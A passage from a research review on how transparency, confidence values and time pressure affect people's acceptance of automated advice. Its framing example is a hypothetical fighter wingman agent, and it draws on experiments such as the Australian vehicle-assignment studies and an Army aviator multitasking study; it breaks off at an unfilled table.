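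A comparison with the students who saw no value suggests that the higher value caused most of this. "Highly confident" reassured people, while "somewhat confident" left them about as suspicious as the students who saw no label. Wrong advice with the higher value was rare, but people accepted 36 per cent of it, compared with 27 per cent of wrong advice without a label. This comparison is rough, because it involves different people and each of them saw only five highly confident errors per display. A pilot would still have good reason to fear such errors, because the agent gives no hint that it is wrong.

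#### Why honest values did so little

In signal detection terms, a confidence value shifts the operator's threshold for accepting a recommendation. A sensible operator who learns that 40 per cent of a set of recommendations are wrong will demand better evidence before accepting any of them, and so will reject more of both the wrong and the right ones. The confidence value doesn't help the operator tell which of the "somewhat confident" recommendations are wrong.

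A value can still improve sensitivity across all the recommendations if the agent gives low values mainly to its errors, because the operator is then strict mainly when the agent is wrong and lenient otherwise.

Suppose a pilot accepts 95 per cent of correct advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice when the value is high, but 80 per cent and 15 per cent when it is low. The pilot's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9 at both levels, so the value changes only the pilot's bias. Suppose also that the agent is right 75 per cent of the time. The table shows the pilot's performance with three kinds of value and with no value. The no-value case assumes the same sensitivity and a bias halfway between the biases at the high and low levels.

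| Confidence value | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy | Overall d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 74.1% | 85.5% | 1.89 |
| Unrelated to errors: low for half the right advice and half the wrong | 87.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 1.75 |
| As in the experiment: low for 30 of 75 right and 20 of 25 wrong | 89.0% | 80.0% | 86.8% | 2.07 |
| More precise: low for 10 of 75 right and 20 of 25 wrong | 93.0% | 80.0% | 89.8% | 2.32 |

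An uncertainty value unrelated to the agent's errors does harm because it makes the pilot strict and lenient at the wrong times. The experiment's values, which are related to the errors, help in only about one decision in a hundred. They also mark 30 sound recommendations as uncertain. The more precise value helps more because it marks the same number of errors but fewer sound recommendations.

Tatasciore and colleagues could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the third row. Their students varied so much that the true effect of the confidence value on d′ could be anywhere between a loss and a gain of about 0.3. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit, but a modest one is still possible.

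The table also assumes that the confidence value gives the pilot new information. Suppose Wingman Two lowers its confidence only when there is fog on the route, and the pilot can already see the fog and distrusts any plan that crosses it. The value would track the agent's errors quite well but add nothing to the pilot's judgement. A pilot who took the fog and the low value as two separate warnings might even reject sound plans.

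#### Confidence and checking

Tatasciore and colleagues had also hoped that a low confidence value would prompt people to examine the agent's reasoning more closely. If it did, confidence values should have helped most when the display gave more information to examine. Each student used both a simple display and a fuller one that added reasoning and projected effects. The fuller display raised d′ from 1.79 to 2.18 without confidence values and from 1.83 to 2.13 with them, so combining the two had no extra benefit. Students took longer when the value was low, but the extra time does not seem to have made them better at finding errors.

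Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe one by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to make decisions about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case followed its wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But when its confidence was low, the aid was right only 25 per cent of the time, and some pilots did the opposite of whatever it advised in those cases. This was a good rule, although it made them reject the correct advice too. The same rule would have led to the wrong choice 60 per cent of the time if applied to the Recommender's "somewhat confident" advice.

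Bartlett and McCarley had students judge whether blue or orange dots filled more of an image, and told them how certain an aid was. This didn't help, whether the certainty was given as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. Graded alarms, which add a middle step such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high", have worked better. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that people in the alarm experiments were also doing another task, and may have needed a quick guide to where to direct their attention. Fighter pilots also have more than one task at a time, so a confidence value may help them more than it helped the students, who had only one.

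A design team can learn a good deal before testing the agent with pilots by running it through simulated missions and recording its confidence alongside its errors. The usual check, whether the agent is right about 90 per cent of the time when it displays 90 per cent, is necessary but not enough. An agent that is right 75 per cent of the time and always displays "75%" passes this check, but the pilot can't tell from the display which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. The team also needs to count how many errors and how many sound recommendations receive low confidence values.

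If low values have a few common causes, such as an old radar fix or a weak signal, the display could show the cause instead of the value, which might let the pilot resolve the doubt. The team would have to repeat the count after each software update.

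## Showing all three layers at once

The University of Western Australia and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have tested a display that shows all three layers in a series of experiments using the Recommender, the decision aid already described. Their results are more consistent than the Army's, partly because they used much the same task throughout.

### The Australian task

Each mission shows a map with a search area, two uncrewed vehicles and their routes. Each vehicle has scores for time to arrive, fuel use and how easily someone could discover it, and lower is better for all three. The scores have weights that add up to 100 per cent. The right choice is the vehicle with the lower scores on measures that together carry more than half the weight.

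Yellow symbols on the map mark environmental factors, such as rain or traffic, and show which score each factor affects and by how much. A factor counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route. The Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. The participant picks one and then learns whether it was the right choice.

In this invented mission, a thunderstorm on Vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes.

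| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 45% | 30, or 44 with the storm | 36 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 35 |
| Fuel | 10% | 50 | 60 |

Without the storm, Vehicle 1 is better on time and fuel, together worth 55 per cent. With the storm, it is better only on fuel, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice. A Recommender that leaves out the storm will wrongly propose Vehicle 1. One that includes the storm but adds only 10 minutes for it will wrongly estimate Vehicle 1's time at 40 minutes, but will still propose Vehicle 2. The experimenters included harmless errors of this kind in some missions.

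The low display, which the researchers equate roughly with the action layer, shows the Recommender's proposal and a table of the weights, with taller rows for larger weights. The high display, meant to cover all three layers, also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score and adds three bar charts. The factors the Recommender counted appear above each bar, with the amount it added or subtracted for each. A green outline marks the better bar.

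If the Recommender missed the storm, Vehicle 1's bar would show 30 minutes with no storm symbol above it. Participants could find this and every other error in the task by comparing the chart with the map. The high display was meant to cover all three layers, but it omits uncertainty.

### Showing the working

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared a medium display with the high one. Its 193 participants were split into four groups, each with one of the displays and a Recommender that was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. They had up to 60 seconds per mission.

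The medium display gave the weights, the "better" and "poorer" labels and the final scores. The high display added the factors and amounts behind each score. The researchers equate the medium display with action and reasoning, so in their terms the two displays differed only in the projection layer. These layer names fit loosely, because a final score such as "44 minutes" is already a forecast, and the factors behind it look more like reasoning. In effect, the experiment tested whether people benefit from seeing how the agent reached its scores.

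Average time for correct decisions fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. Correct acceptances rose from 88 to 94 per cent, although Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Correct rejections did not change significantly.

That extra judgement may account for some of the time saved. People had to redo the sum to check a final score on the medium display, whereas on the high display they could compare each part of the sum with the map. The later experiment in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* had a similar result. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 with the medium amount and 15.7 with the full amount, though only the people with extra information had to judge its accuracy. Showing a calculated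 result without its working may therefore produce the slowest of the three displays.

The display had no effect on trust, but the Recommender's reliability had a large effect. Average trust was 2.3 out of 5 for the less reliable Recommender and 3.1 for the more reliable one. Trust followed the agent's performance, which is close to what the Army researchers wanted from a transparent agent.

Transparency also helped keep people from rejecting too much good advice. With the medium display, people accepted less of the correct advice when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the high display, its reliability made no significant difference to how often they accepted correct advice.

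When the advice was wrong, however, people with the high display rejected 76 per cent of it from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the display less closely when the Recommender was usually right. But people with the medium display rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable Recommender's wrong advice, hardly more than those with the high display, and the data do not establish that the two displays differed in this respect. The figures for the more reliable Recommender are also imprecise, because each person saw only 12 missions with any error, and some of those errors were harmless.

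### Less checking: efficiency or complacency?

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured participants' checking of an aid's advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they used it. The researchers also varied the financial stakes of each decision. When the stakes were high, participants checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

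Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload. It reduced use of the calculator and removed the extra time people otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions. Loft and colleagues counted both as benefits.

This can reasonably be called efficiency, since repeating sums that the display already shows wastes effort. Some theorists also argue that people should check a reliable aid less often, because each check is less likely to find an error.

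With the calculator, however, people work out the answer themselves, while the display shows the aid's own account of how it reached its answer. Someone who reads that account without comparing it with the map has checked very little.

Whether the loss matters depends on which checks people drop. Suppose an agent gives right advice 80 times in 100, and a fuller display leads operators to check 30 recommendations instead of 50. If all 20 dropped checks concern right advice, the operators save time and lose no chance to catch wrong advice. If they drop checks at random, about four of the 20 will concern wrong advice. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording which recommendations people check and counting correct rejections separately for checked and unchecked advice, since the total number of checks falls by the same amount in both cases.

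Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful, either. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' two 2025 experiments, participants also lost more of their bonus for mistakes on high-risk missions. The larger penalty had no effect on accuracy, decision time or bias.

### Six experiments together

In the same 2025 article, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their laboratory's experiments that compared the low and high displays. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

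The table's second column gives the pooled results, and the third gives typical sizes from the 64 students in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment who saw no confidence values.

| Measure | Pooled effect of the high display | Low and high displays in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | Higher | 85%, 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant change | 72%, 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | Higher | 1.79, 2.18 |
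| Response bias, c | Stronger leaning towards accepting | −0.23, −0.40 |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter | 11.9, 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | Lower | 4.6, 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | Higher | 2.3, 2.6 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | Higher | 57, 61 (not significant alone) |

The pooled results for decision time exclude one experiment in which the researchers varied the time available. The pooled results for workload, trust and usability exclude the first 2025 experiment, which mixed the two displays in one block.

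This is good evidence that the high display helps students do this task faster and with less effort. Higher trust is less clearly a benefit, since the Recommender was equally reliable with both displays.

#### The two newest experiments

Neither of the 2025 experiments found a significant gain in sensitivity. In the first, the 73 students had six seconds to study the weights and factors before each recommendation. That preview may have given them some of what the high display would otherwise have added. They also switched displays between missions, which may have kept them from developing a routine for reading the high display.

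The second experiment, with 88 students, removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. In a third block, participants chose their display. The high display again raised correct acceptances, and this time it also sped up correct decisions. The overall test for a difference in sensitivity across the three conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), but the estimated gain from the low display to the high one was reliably above zero. The result is therefore closer to those of the earlier experiments than the overall test alone suggests.

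The benefit of the high-transparency display seems to depend on practice. It had no advantage in participants' first block, but by the third block it had moderate advantages in correct acceptance, sensitivity and speed. Testing a full display on people who are new to it may miss much of its value.

#### What the pool leaves out

All six experiments came from one laboratory and used nearly the same task, so they are easy to combine but provide little evidence about other tasks. Because the four earlier ones all showed a gain in sensitivity, the pool seems to exclude two less favourable experiments on similar tasks, although Loft worked on both. In the decision-risk experiment, transparency didn't improve accuracy, and in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, it made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Including these two experiments would probably have reduced the pooled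 gain.

### What the wider reviews found

Reviews of other tasks also find that transparency usually helps, but their conclusions differ in strength. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five experiments in 2020. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, and one sign of higher workload, from pupil size. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

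Van de Merwe and colleagues' 2022 review grouped its 17 experiments by what people had to do. The evidence was best where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in, while the effects were unclear where they only watched. Of the six experiments with proposals, correct acceptance and correct rejection both improved in three, and workload changed in none. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because statistical reporting varied too much between the experiments.

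According to Pharmer and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency had a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. The analysis covers many kinds of transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an aid works, so a designer can't use its large average to predict the effect of the three SAT layers.

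The pooled Australian results match Sargent and colleagues' finding that people become more accurate and rely more on the automation, but differ from van de Merwe and colleagues' findings on correct rejection. Van de Merwe and colleagues' three favourable experiments include both IMPACT experiments, where participants could check the agent against their messages and the fullest displays stated what the agent was uncertain about. In the Australian task, people had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number among the Recommender's calculations, with no hint of where to look. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though no one has tested it directly.

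### Why good advice benefits most

Sensitivity can rise even if people don't reject wrong advice more often. In the 2024 figures, about nine-tenths of the gain in sensitivity came from people accepting correct advice more often.

In signal detection terms, people could tell right advice from wrong more easily with the high display, but they also lowered their threshold for accepting advice. The better discrimination should have increased correct rejections, but the lower threshold cancelled almost all of that increase. If people had discriminated equally well but kept the bias they had with the low display, they would have accepted 89 per cent of right advice and rejected 77 per cent of wrong advice. They actually accepted 91 per cent and rejected 73 per cent.

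Lowering the threshold was sensible in this task because the Recommender was right three times out of four and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The best bias was about −0.56 by the formula given earlier, so participants would have scored even better by accepting more.

The design of the high display may also favour accepting the advice. Its labels, outlines and bars give people several quick ways to confirm correct advice, but many of these features still support the advice when it is wrong. In the storm example, "better" and a green outline would both mark Vehicle 1's arrival time, while the only sign of the mistake would be a missing symbol, which people would notice only if they already knew to look for it.

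There is only weak evidence for the simpler explanation that people stop examining the details once they have a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, people correctly judged whether the information was accurate in 93 per cent of missions with a recommendation and 94 per cent of those without one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to explain why people accept more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

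Some people may also use the extra detail better than others. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that greater transparency improved accuracy only among people with higher attention control, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore the rest. Fighter pilots may well have more of this ability than the average student, but they also have to filter out far more irrelevant information.

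### When accepting bad advice is the costly error

In the 2024 figures, the benefit of the high display depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, students rejected 11.25 right ones with the low display and 6.75 with the high one. They accepted about 7 wrong ones with either display. If each mistake of either kind does one unit of harm, the high display cuts the total from 18.25 units to 13.75, or by about a quarter. If accepting wrong advice does 20 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total falls only from 151.25 to 146.75, or by 3 per cent.

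If the high display lowered correct rejections by two percentage points, operators would accept one more wrong recommendation in every 200. That would outweigh the display's benefit wherever accepting wrong advice is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice. An experiment with 64 people could easily miss a change that small.

The full display is therefore a good choice for search routes if pilots have time to read it, but results so far give little reason to expect it to reduce wrong attacks when pilots identify targets. A designer who needs fewer wrong attacks should require a measured rise in correct rejections and not accept higher sensitivity or faster decisions instead.

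The display could still be useful for targets if pilots kept a stricter threshold. If the students had kept their original bias, total harm at the ratio of 20 to one would have fallen by about a fifth instead of 3 per cent. But urging people to be careful may not keep their threshold strict. Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, gave some participants feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

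Another approach is to make omissions visible. The Recommender can't flag a storm it has missed, but separate software could compare the Recommender's inputs with the map and display "Storm on route, not counted". The operator could then judge a specific discrepancy instead of searching a full set of charts for something missing. The Australian experiments did not test such a warning, and it would work only when the map has information that the Recommender lacks.

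## Decisions that must be made in seconds

A full display can improve a pilot's judgement only if the pilot has time to read it. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the proposed action and the projected outcome might be enough when time is short, but they cited no experiment to support this. Apparently nobody has tested that combination since.

The suggestion is plausible, because a pilot can compare a forecast directly with what the mission needs. But it would remove the kind of short reason that helped busy participants in the convoy experiment reject wrong detours. Which layer a hurried pilot can do without probably depends on how the agent tends to fail. The pilot needs the reason if Wingman Two often chases radars that another flight is already handling, and the forecast if it often leaves gaps in the patrol at bad moments.

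### Halving the time to decide

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of the automation's errors and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

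When the same laboratory gave students up to 25 seconds for this kind of task, their correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. A 12-second deadline would therefore cut short only the slower decisions, but it still did measurable harm. An eight-second deadline would probably cut short most decisions.

The fuller display could have offset the time pressure only by helping more at 12 seconds than at 25. It did not, so the gain may have been the same at both deadlines or smaller at 12 seconds. These invented sensitivities show why the difference between these two cases matters.

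| | Simple display, d′ | Fuller display, d′ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 seconds, if the gain is the same | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 12 seconds, if the gain is smaller | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

If the gain from the fuller display is the same under time pressure, a hurried operator using it does as well as an unhurried one using the simple display, and the designer should keep the extra information. If the gain has shrunk to 0.1, people are not using most of that information, and at eight seconds it might start to hinder them. Tatasciore and Loft concluded that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. This suggests a smaller gain, but their main finding is consistent with either case.

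Fighter pilots also have other work to do while they decide. Tatasciore and colleagues note in their 2025 article that transparency does not seem to offset the negative effect of a second task either. They take both results as a sign that participants did not make the best use of the extra information to verify the advice.

### Hurried people and very reliable aids

Researchers have studied shorter deadlines in simpler tasks, where an aid gives an answer without explaining it. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people less sensitive to the targets when they worked unaided, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice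 without checking thoroughly. With or without time pressure, people using the aid were less sensitive than the aid would have been alone.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar gap. Their 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. The experimenters told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

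| Time to look at the faces | Final accuracy with the system's help | Answers changed after seeing the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Anyone who copied every answer from the system would have scored 92.3 per cent. Instead, participants overruled many of its correct answers and adopted some of its wrong ones. Hua and colleagues did not find that time pressure made people adopt significantly more of its wrong answers, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a good test.

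A pilot may know something that a reliable wingman doesn't, such as that another flight is already hunting the radar. The people matching faces knew nothing that the system didn't, so these results don't necessarily mean that a hurried pilot should accept everything the wingman proposes. When people have something to check the advice against, they can do better than the aid. The Recommender in the 2024 experiment on confidence values was right in 75 per cent of missions. Students who saw its advice without confidence values made the right choice in about 82 per cent of missions with the low display and 86 per cent with the high one. They had up to 25 seconds, and it is unknown whether they would still have beaten the Recommender with only eight.

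Some older experiments found that time pressure can improve people's performance with an automated aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an aid when they were short of time, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes similar work by Rice and Keller, in which unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* did not reproduce the benefit with a moderately reliable aid.

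These findings make sense if time pressure mainly makes people more inclined to accept advice, which helps when the agent is nearly always right. But a hurried pilot is less able to notice when the agent has become less reliable.

#### Looking before the advice arrives

The order in which people see the evidence and the advice may also matter. In Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time lowered performance only for people who had no aid.

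If the eight seconds start when the proposal appears, the pilot can't inspect the situation first. But a wingman could mark a new radar on the map as soon as it detects the signal and propose a detour a few seconds later, giving the pilot a chance to assess the radar before seeing the advice. The mark adds no reading time to the proposal and may let the designer shorten the proposal's explanation. It would help only pilots who look at the map during those few seconds, and it would be worth testing against a display that shows the radar and the detour at the same time.

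### Ship navigators and the cost of reading reasons

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) measured how long 34 professional ship navigators took to read and interpret displays from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

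More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without raising their mental workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Measuring only workload would have missed this delay. An explanation that feels easy to read may still take too long for a pilot with a deadline.

The delay is unlikely to be due to the display's designers ignoring its users. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the research team observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work, and later developed the interface in workshops with five.

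Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that navigators with a more transparent display still understood the system's reasoning well. Showing the system's reasoning may therefore be most useful in crowded situations, but these also take the longest to understand and may leave a pilot the least time to decide.

The navigators had to interpret the system's plans, so the experiment shows what they understood and how quickly. It gives no direct evidence about whether they would have stopped a bad manoeuvre. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when applying these principles to time-critical work.

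### Fitting the message into eight seconds

When Wingman Two's proposal is put into words, its layers quickly use up the time. The table is based on assumed rates of four words a second for reading and two and a half for listening, which is an ordinary speaking pace. The short reason is "Missile radar, not on map".

| Layers in the message | Words | Reading time | Left of 8 seconds | Time if spoken |
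|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 6 | 1.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Action and short reason | 11 | 2.75 seconds | 5.25 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Action and projection | 16 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Action, short reason and projection | 21 | 5.25 seconds | 2.75 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Action and full reasoning | 26 | 6.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| All three in full | 36 | 9 seconds | None | 14.4 seconds |

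Action and projection together take four seconds, so the combination Chen and colleagues suggested fits the time available. But the length of the wording matters as much as the choice of layers. Cutting the reasoning from 20 words to five saves 3.75 seconds, and including this shorter version with action and projection adds only 1.25 seconds, so a designer should try shortening a layer before removing it.

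The pilot can't spend all of the remaining time thinking. Suppose it takes one second to notice the message and look at it, and another to press the veto button. A message giving only the action and projection then leaves two seconds to judge the plan, and adding the short reason reduces this to three-quarters of a second. If the pilot is watching another aircraft when the message appears and looks down three seconds late, even the shorter message leaves no time to judge the plan. Evaluators should therefore start timing when the message appears, whether or not the pilot has looked at it.

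#### Symbols

Symbols can save much of this time. Gegoff and colleagues think that their 2023 high-transparency display sped up decisions and reduced workload because it used icons and graphs, while most earlier experiments had used text. They did not compare the same information in both formats, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

A designer can also simplify the facts before drawing them. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) explained an agent's goals by grouping situations to which the agent assigned about the same value. People reported more workload as the explanations became more complex. Coarser groups were simpler but predicted the agent's values less accurately, and lower accuracy was associated with poorer understanding.

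For Wingman Two, a single "low risk" colour could replace separate symbols for missile zones, terrain and weather. The pilot would read it faster but could no longer see whether the agent had ignored a missile zone. The display should therefore group only factors that the pilot cannot check.

#### Speech

The wingman can speak only the three shortest messages in the table within eight seconds. It can save time by leaving out what the pilot already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested this with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones, each with six changing readings. In each 17-second scene, three or four readings became critical, and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand warned them about either most or only a few of these critical readings.

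One voice assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other estimated what the listener knew from the briefing and shortened its alerts to match, for instance to "battery low". A full alert took 1.5 to 3 times as long to say as a short one. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the short alerts, they also reacted sooner and detected more problems overall, without reporting more mental demand.

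The second assistant gave shorter alerts and also chose which problems to mention. Its advantage was largest when the briefing had covered few of the problems, although its underlying model predicted the largest gain for well-informed listeners. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing the right problems to announce. The experiment shows that people can understand shortened alerts, but it does not test whether they can judge if shortened advice is correct, because both assistants always told the truth.

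The short version also requires knowing what the pilot already knows. The experimenters controlled this through the briefing, but a wingman would have to guess. If it says "radar" and means a new one, a pilot thinking of a radar from the briefing will misunderstand. Adding an aircraft name and a word such as "new" is worth the extra half-second or so.

#### Practice

Pilots who have used a display for months will read it faster than four words a second. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret familiar kinds of design far more efficiently, and that expert chess players rely on learned patterns. A pilot who has seen "Leaving patrol to investigate" a hundred times will recognise the phrase as a unit and need to read only what follows. Fixed wording in a fixed position makes this easier, but it also makes a changed word easier to miss. If "Goes unless vetoed" sometimes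 becomes "Waits for approval", the two messages should also differ in colour or shape.

People get little of this practice in laboratory tests. In the second of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants began with a 25-minute training presentation and 20 practice missions without the aid, and the high-transparency display helped only in later blocks. A new display that fails an eight-second test after an hour of training might pass it after a month of training.

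### When no time is left to consult the pilot

Some decisions must be made too quickly for the pilot to read anything. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014, acts without the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has not acted and the last chance to recover is close, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This can save a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented, and a conscious pilot can override the system.

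The system acts late on purpose because F-16 pilots often dive or fly low deliberately, and earlier recoveries would interrupt them. In 2016, Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues reported that test pilots' trust in the system depended on the absence of needless activations, a recovery manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. In later interviews with F-16 pilots, published in 2017, they found that the system's record of saving lives strengthened trust, though pilots kept a healthy scepticism. They also found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate an activation could change how they fly.

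Pilots therefore learned most of what they needed to know about the system before it acted. That works well for avoiding the ground because the task is narrow and the pilot almost always wants to avoid a crash. Testers can also check the recovery against thousands of simulated dives. Wingman Two's detour is different because whether it is a good idea depends on the rest of the mission. A wingman dodging a missile is closer to the F-16 case and could reasonably act first and explain afterwards.

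The harm done by consulting the pilot depends on what happens when the pilot doesn't answer. Suppose an agent's proposals are right 90 per cent of the time, and the pilot is too busy to answer one in five of them. When the pilot does answer in time, suppose they accept 98 per cent of the right proposals and stop half of the wrong ones.

| Rule | Right proposals carried out or wrong ones stopped |
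|---|---|
| Agent acts without consulting the pilot | 90% |
| Agent acts unless the pilot vetoes | 93% |
| Agent acts only with the pilot's approval | 77% |

In this example, the veto rule is best if the action can wait eight seconds, and the approval rule is worst. Approval would be best if wrong actions did far more harm than missed ones, as with firing a weapon. An aircraft about to hit the ground can't wait eight seconds, so the F-16's system has no veto period and relies on the pilot to override a recovery after it begins.

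### How close the tests come to air combat

The experiments with short time limits mostly left out either the explanation or the pilot's other work.

| Task | Time allowed | Explanation of the advice | Other work at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning uncrewed vehicles | 12 or 25 seconds | Low or high display | None |
| Guiding a convoy | 15 seconds | A few words | Threat detection, messages and questions |
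| Monitoring four drones | Three or four problems in 17 seconds | None | Watching 24 readings |
| Screening luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | None | None |
| Matching faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look, no limit on answering | None | None |

Two fighters flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each come 15 kilometres closer during a 25-second decision and about 7 kilometres closer during a 12-second one. Some decisions, such as where to send a wingman to search, can wait that long when the enemy is far away, and the results from the vehicle task are most relevant to these. A pilot with a missile approaching may have only a few seconds, but none of these experiments tested a display meant to cover all three layers with a deadline shorter than 12 seconds.

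The convoy experiment comes closest to the situation of a pilot who has other work to do. Its participants took only 3 to 4 seconds on average to respond, but they did not have to fly an aircraft while they decided.

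## Tests with military and airline pilots

Professional pilots have worked with an agent in a few experiments, and in two of these they also flew a simulated fighter. Most of these experiments varied something other than the layers of the display, such as how an agent takes over a task, how accurate it is or how well its users are trained. Only the experiments with a landing planner for airliners compared showing a proposed action alone with showing it alongside a forecast and reasons.

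### Army aviators with four tasks at once

The sharpest warning against showing pilots more information comes from the experiment that Vogl and colleagues published in November 2025. Their 24 US Army aviators had about 2,600 flight hours on average. Each worked at a desktop simulation with four tasks running at once:

- **System monitoring:** press the matching joystick button within five seconds when a light comes on.
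- **Communications:** listen for a callsign and set the radio to the frequency that follows.
- **Tracking:** hold a drifting circle over a square with the joystick.
- **Resource management:** pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level, while pumps fail at random.

Software could take over any of the tasks. It did them about as well as a novice or slightly better, so handing over everything was not always the best choice. When the aviator's estimated workload rose above an upper threshold, the software either suggested handing over a particular task (voluntary handover) or took it over automatically (forced handover). When workload fell below a lower threshold, the software either suggested that the aviator take a task back or returned it automatically. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of four combinations: voluntary or forced handover, with or without a panel about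 the automation.

#### What the transparent panel showed

Without the panel, aviators saw only a switch for each task. In the voluntary condition, a switch turned red to suggest handing the task over and green to suggest taking it back. The transparent display kept these switches and added three things:

- a graph of the aviator's estimated workload, which the software could calculate for the past ten seconds and forecast for the next five
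- the thresholds at which the software would hand tasks over or back
- controls that let the aviator change, within limits, how the software made its decisions

The workload estimate came from a computer model that gives a score to each combination of tasks. It reflected what was happening on the screen, so a pilot who found the radio easy would see the same estimate as one who struggled with it.

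This panel is hard to place in the SAT model. The thresholds are reasons for a handover, and the five-second forecast is a projection, but both concern the pilot's workload. The panel is closest to the human-state model that Lyons added to the Air Force list. A pilot deciding whether to hand the radio over to the software would also want to know how often the software sets the wrong frequency, which the panel did not show.

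#### Results that point both ways

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload (η² = 0.35) and lowered situation awareness, including comprehension and projection (η² = 0.29). Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. Each figure comes from a combined test of ten measures, which shows that scores differed between the two displays. Only the individual measures can show what got better or worse.

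| Measure | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
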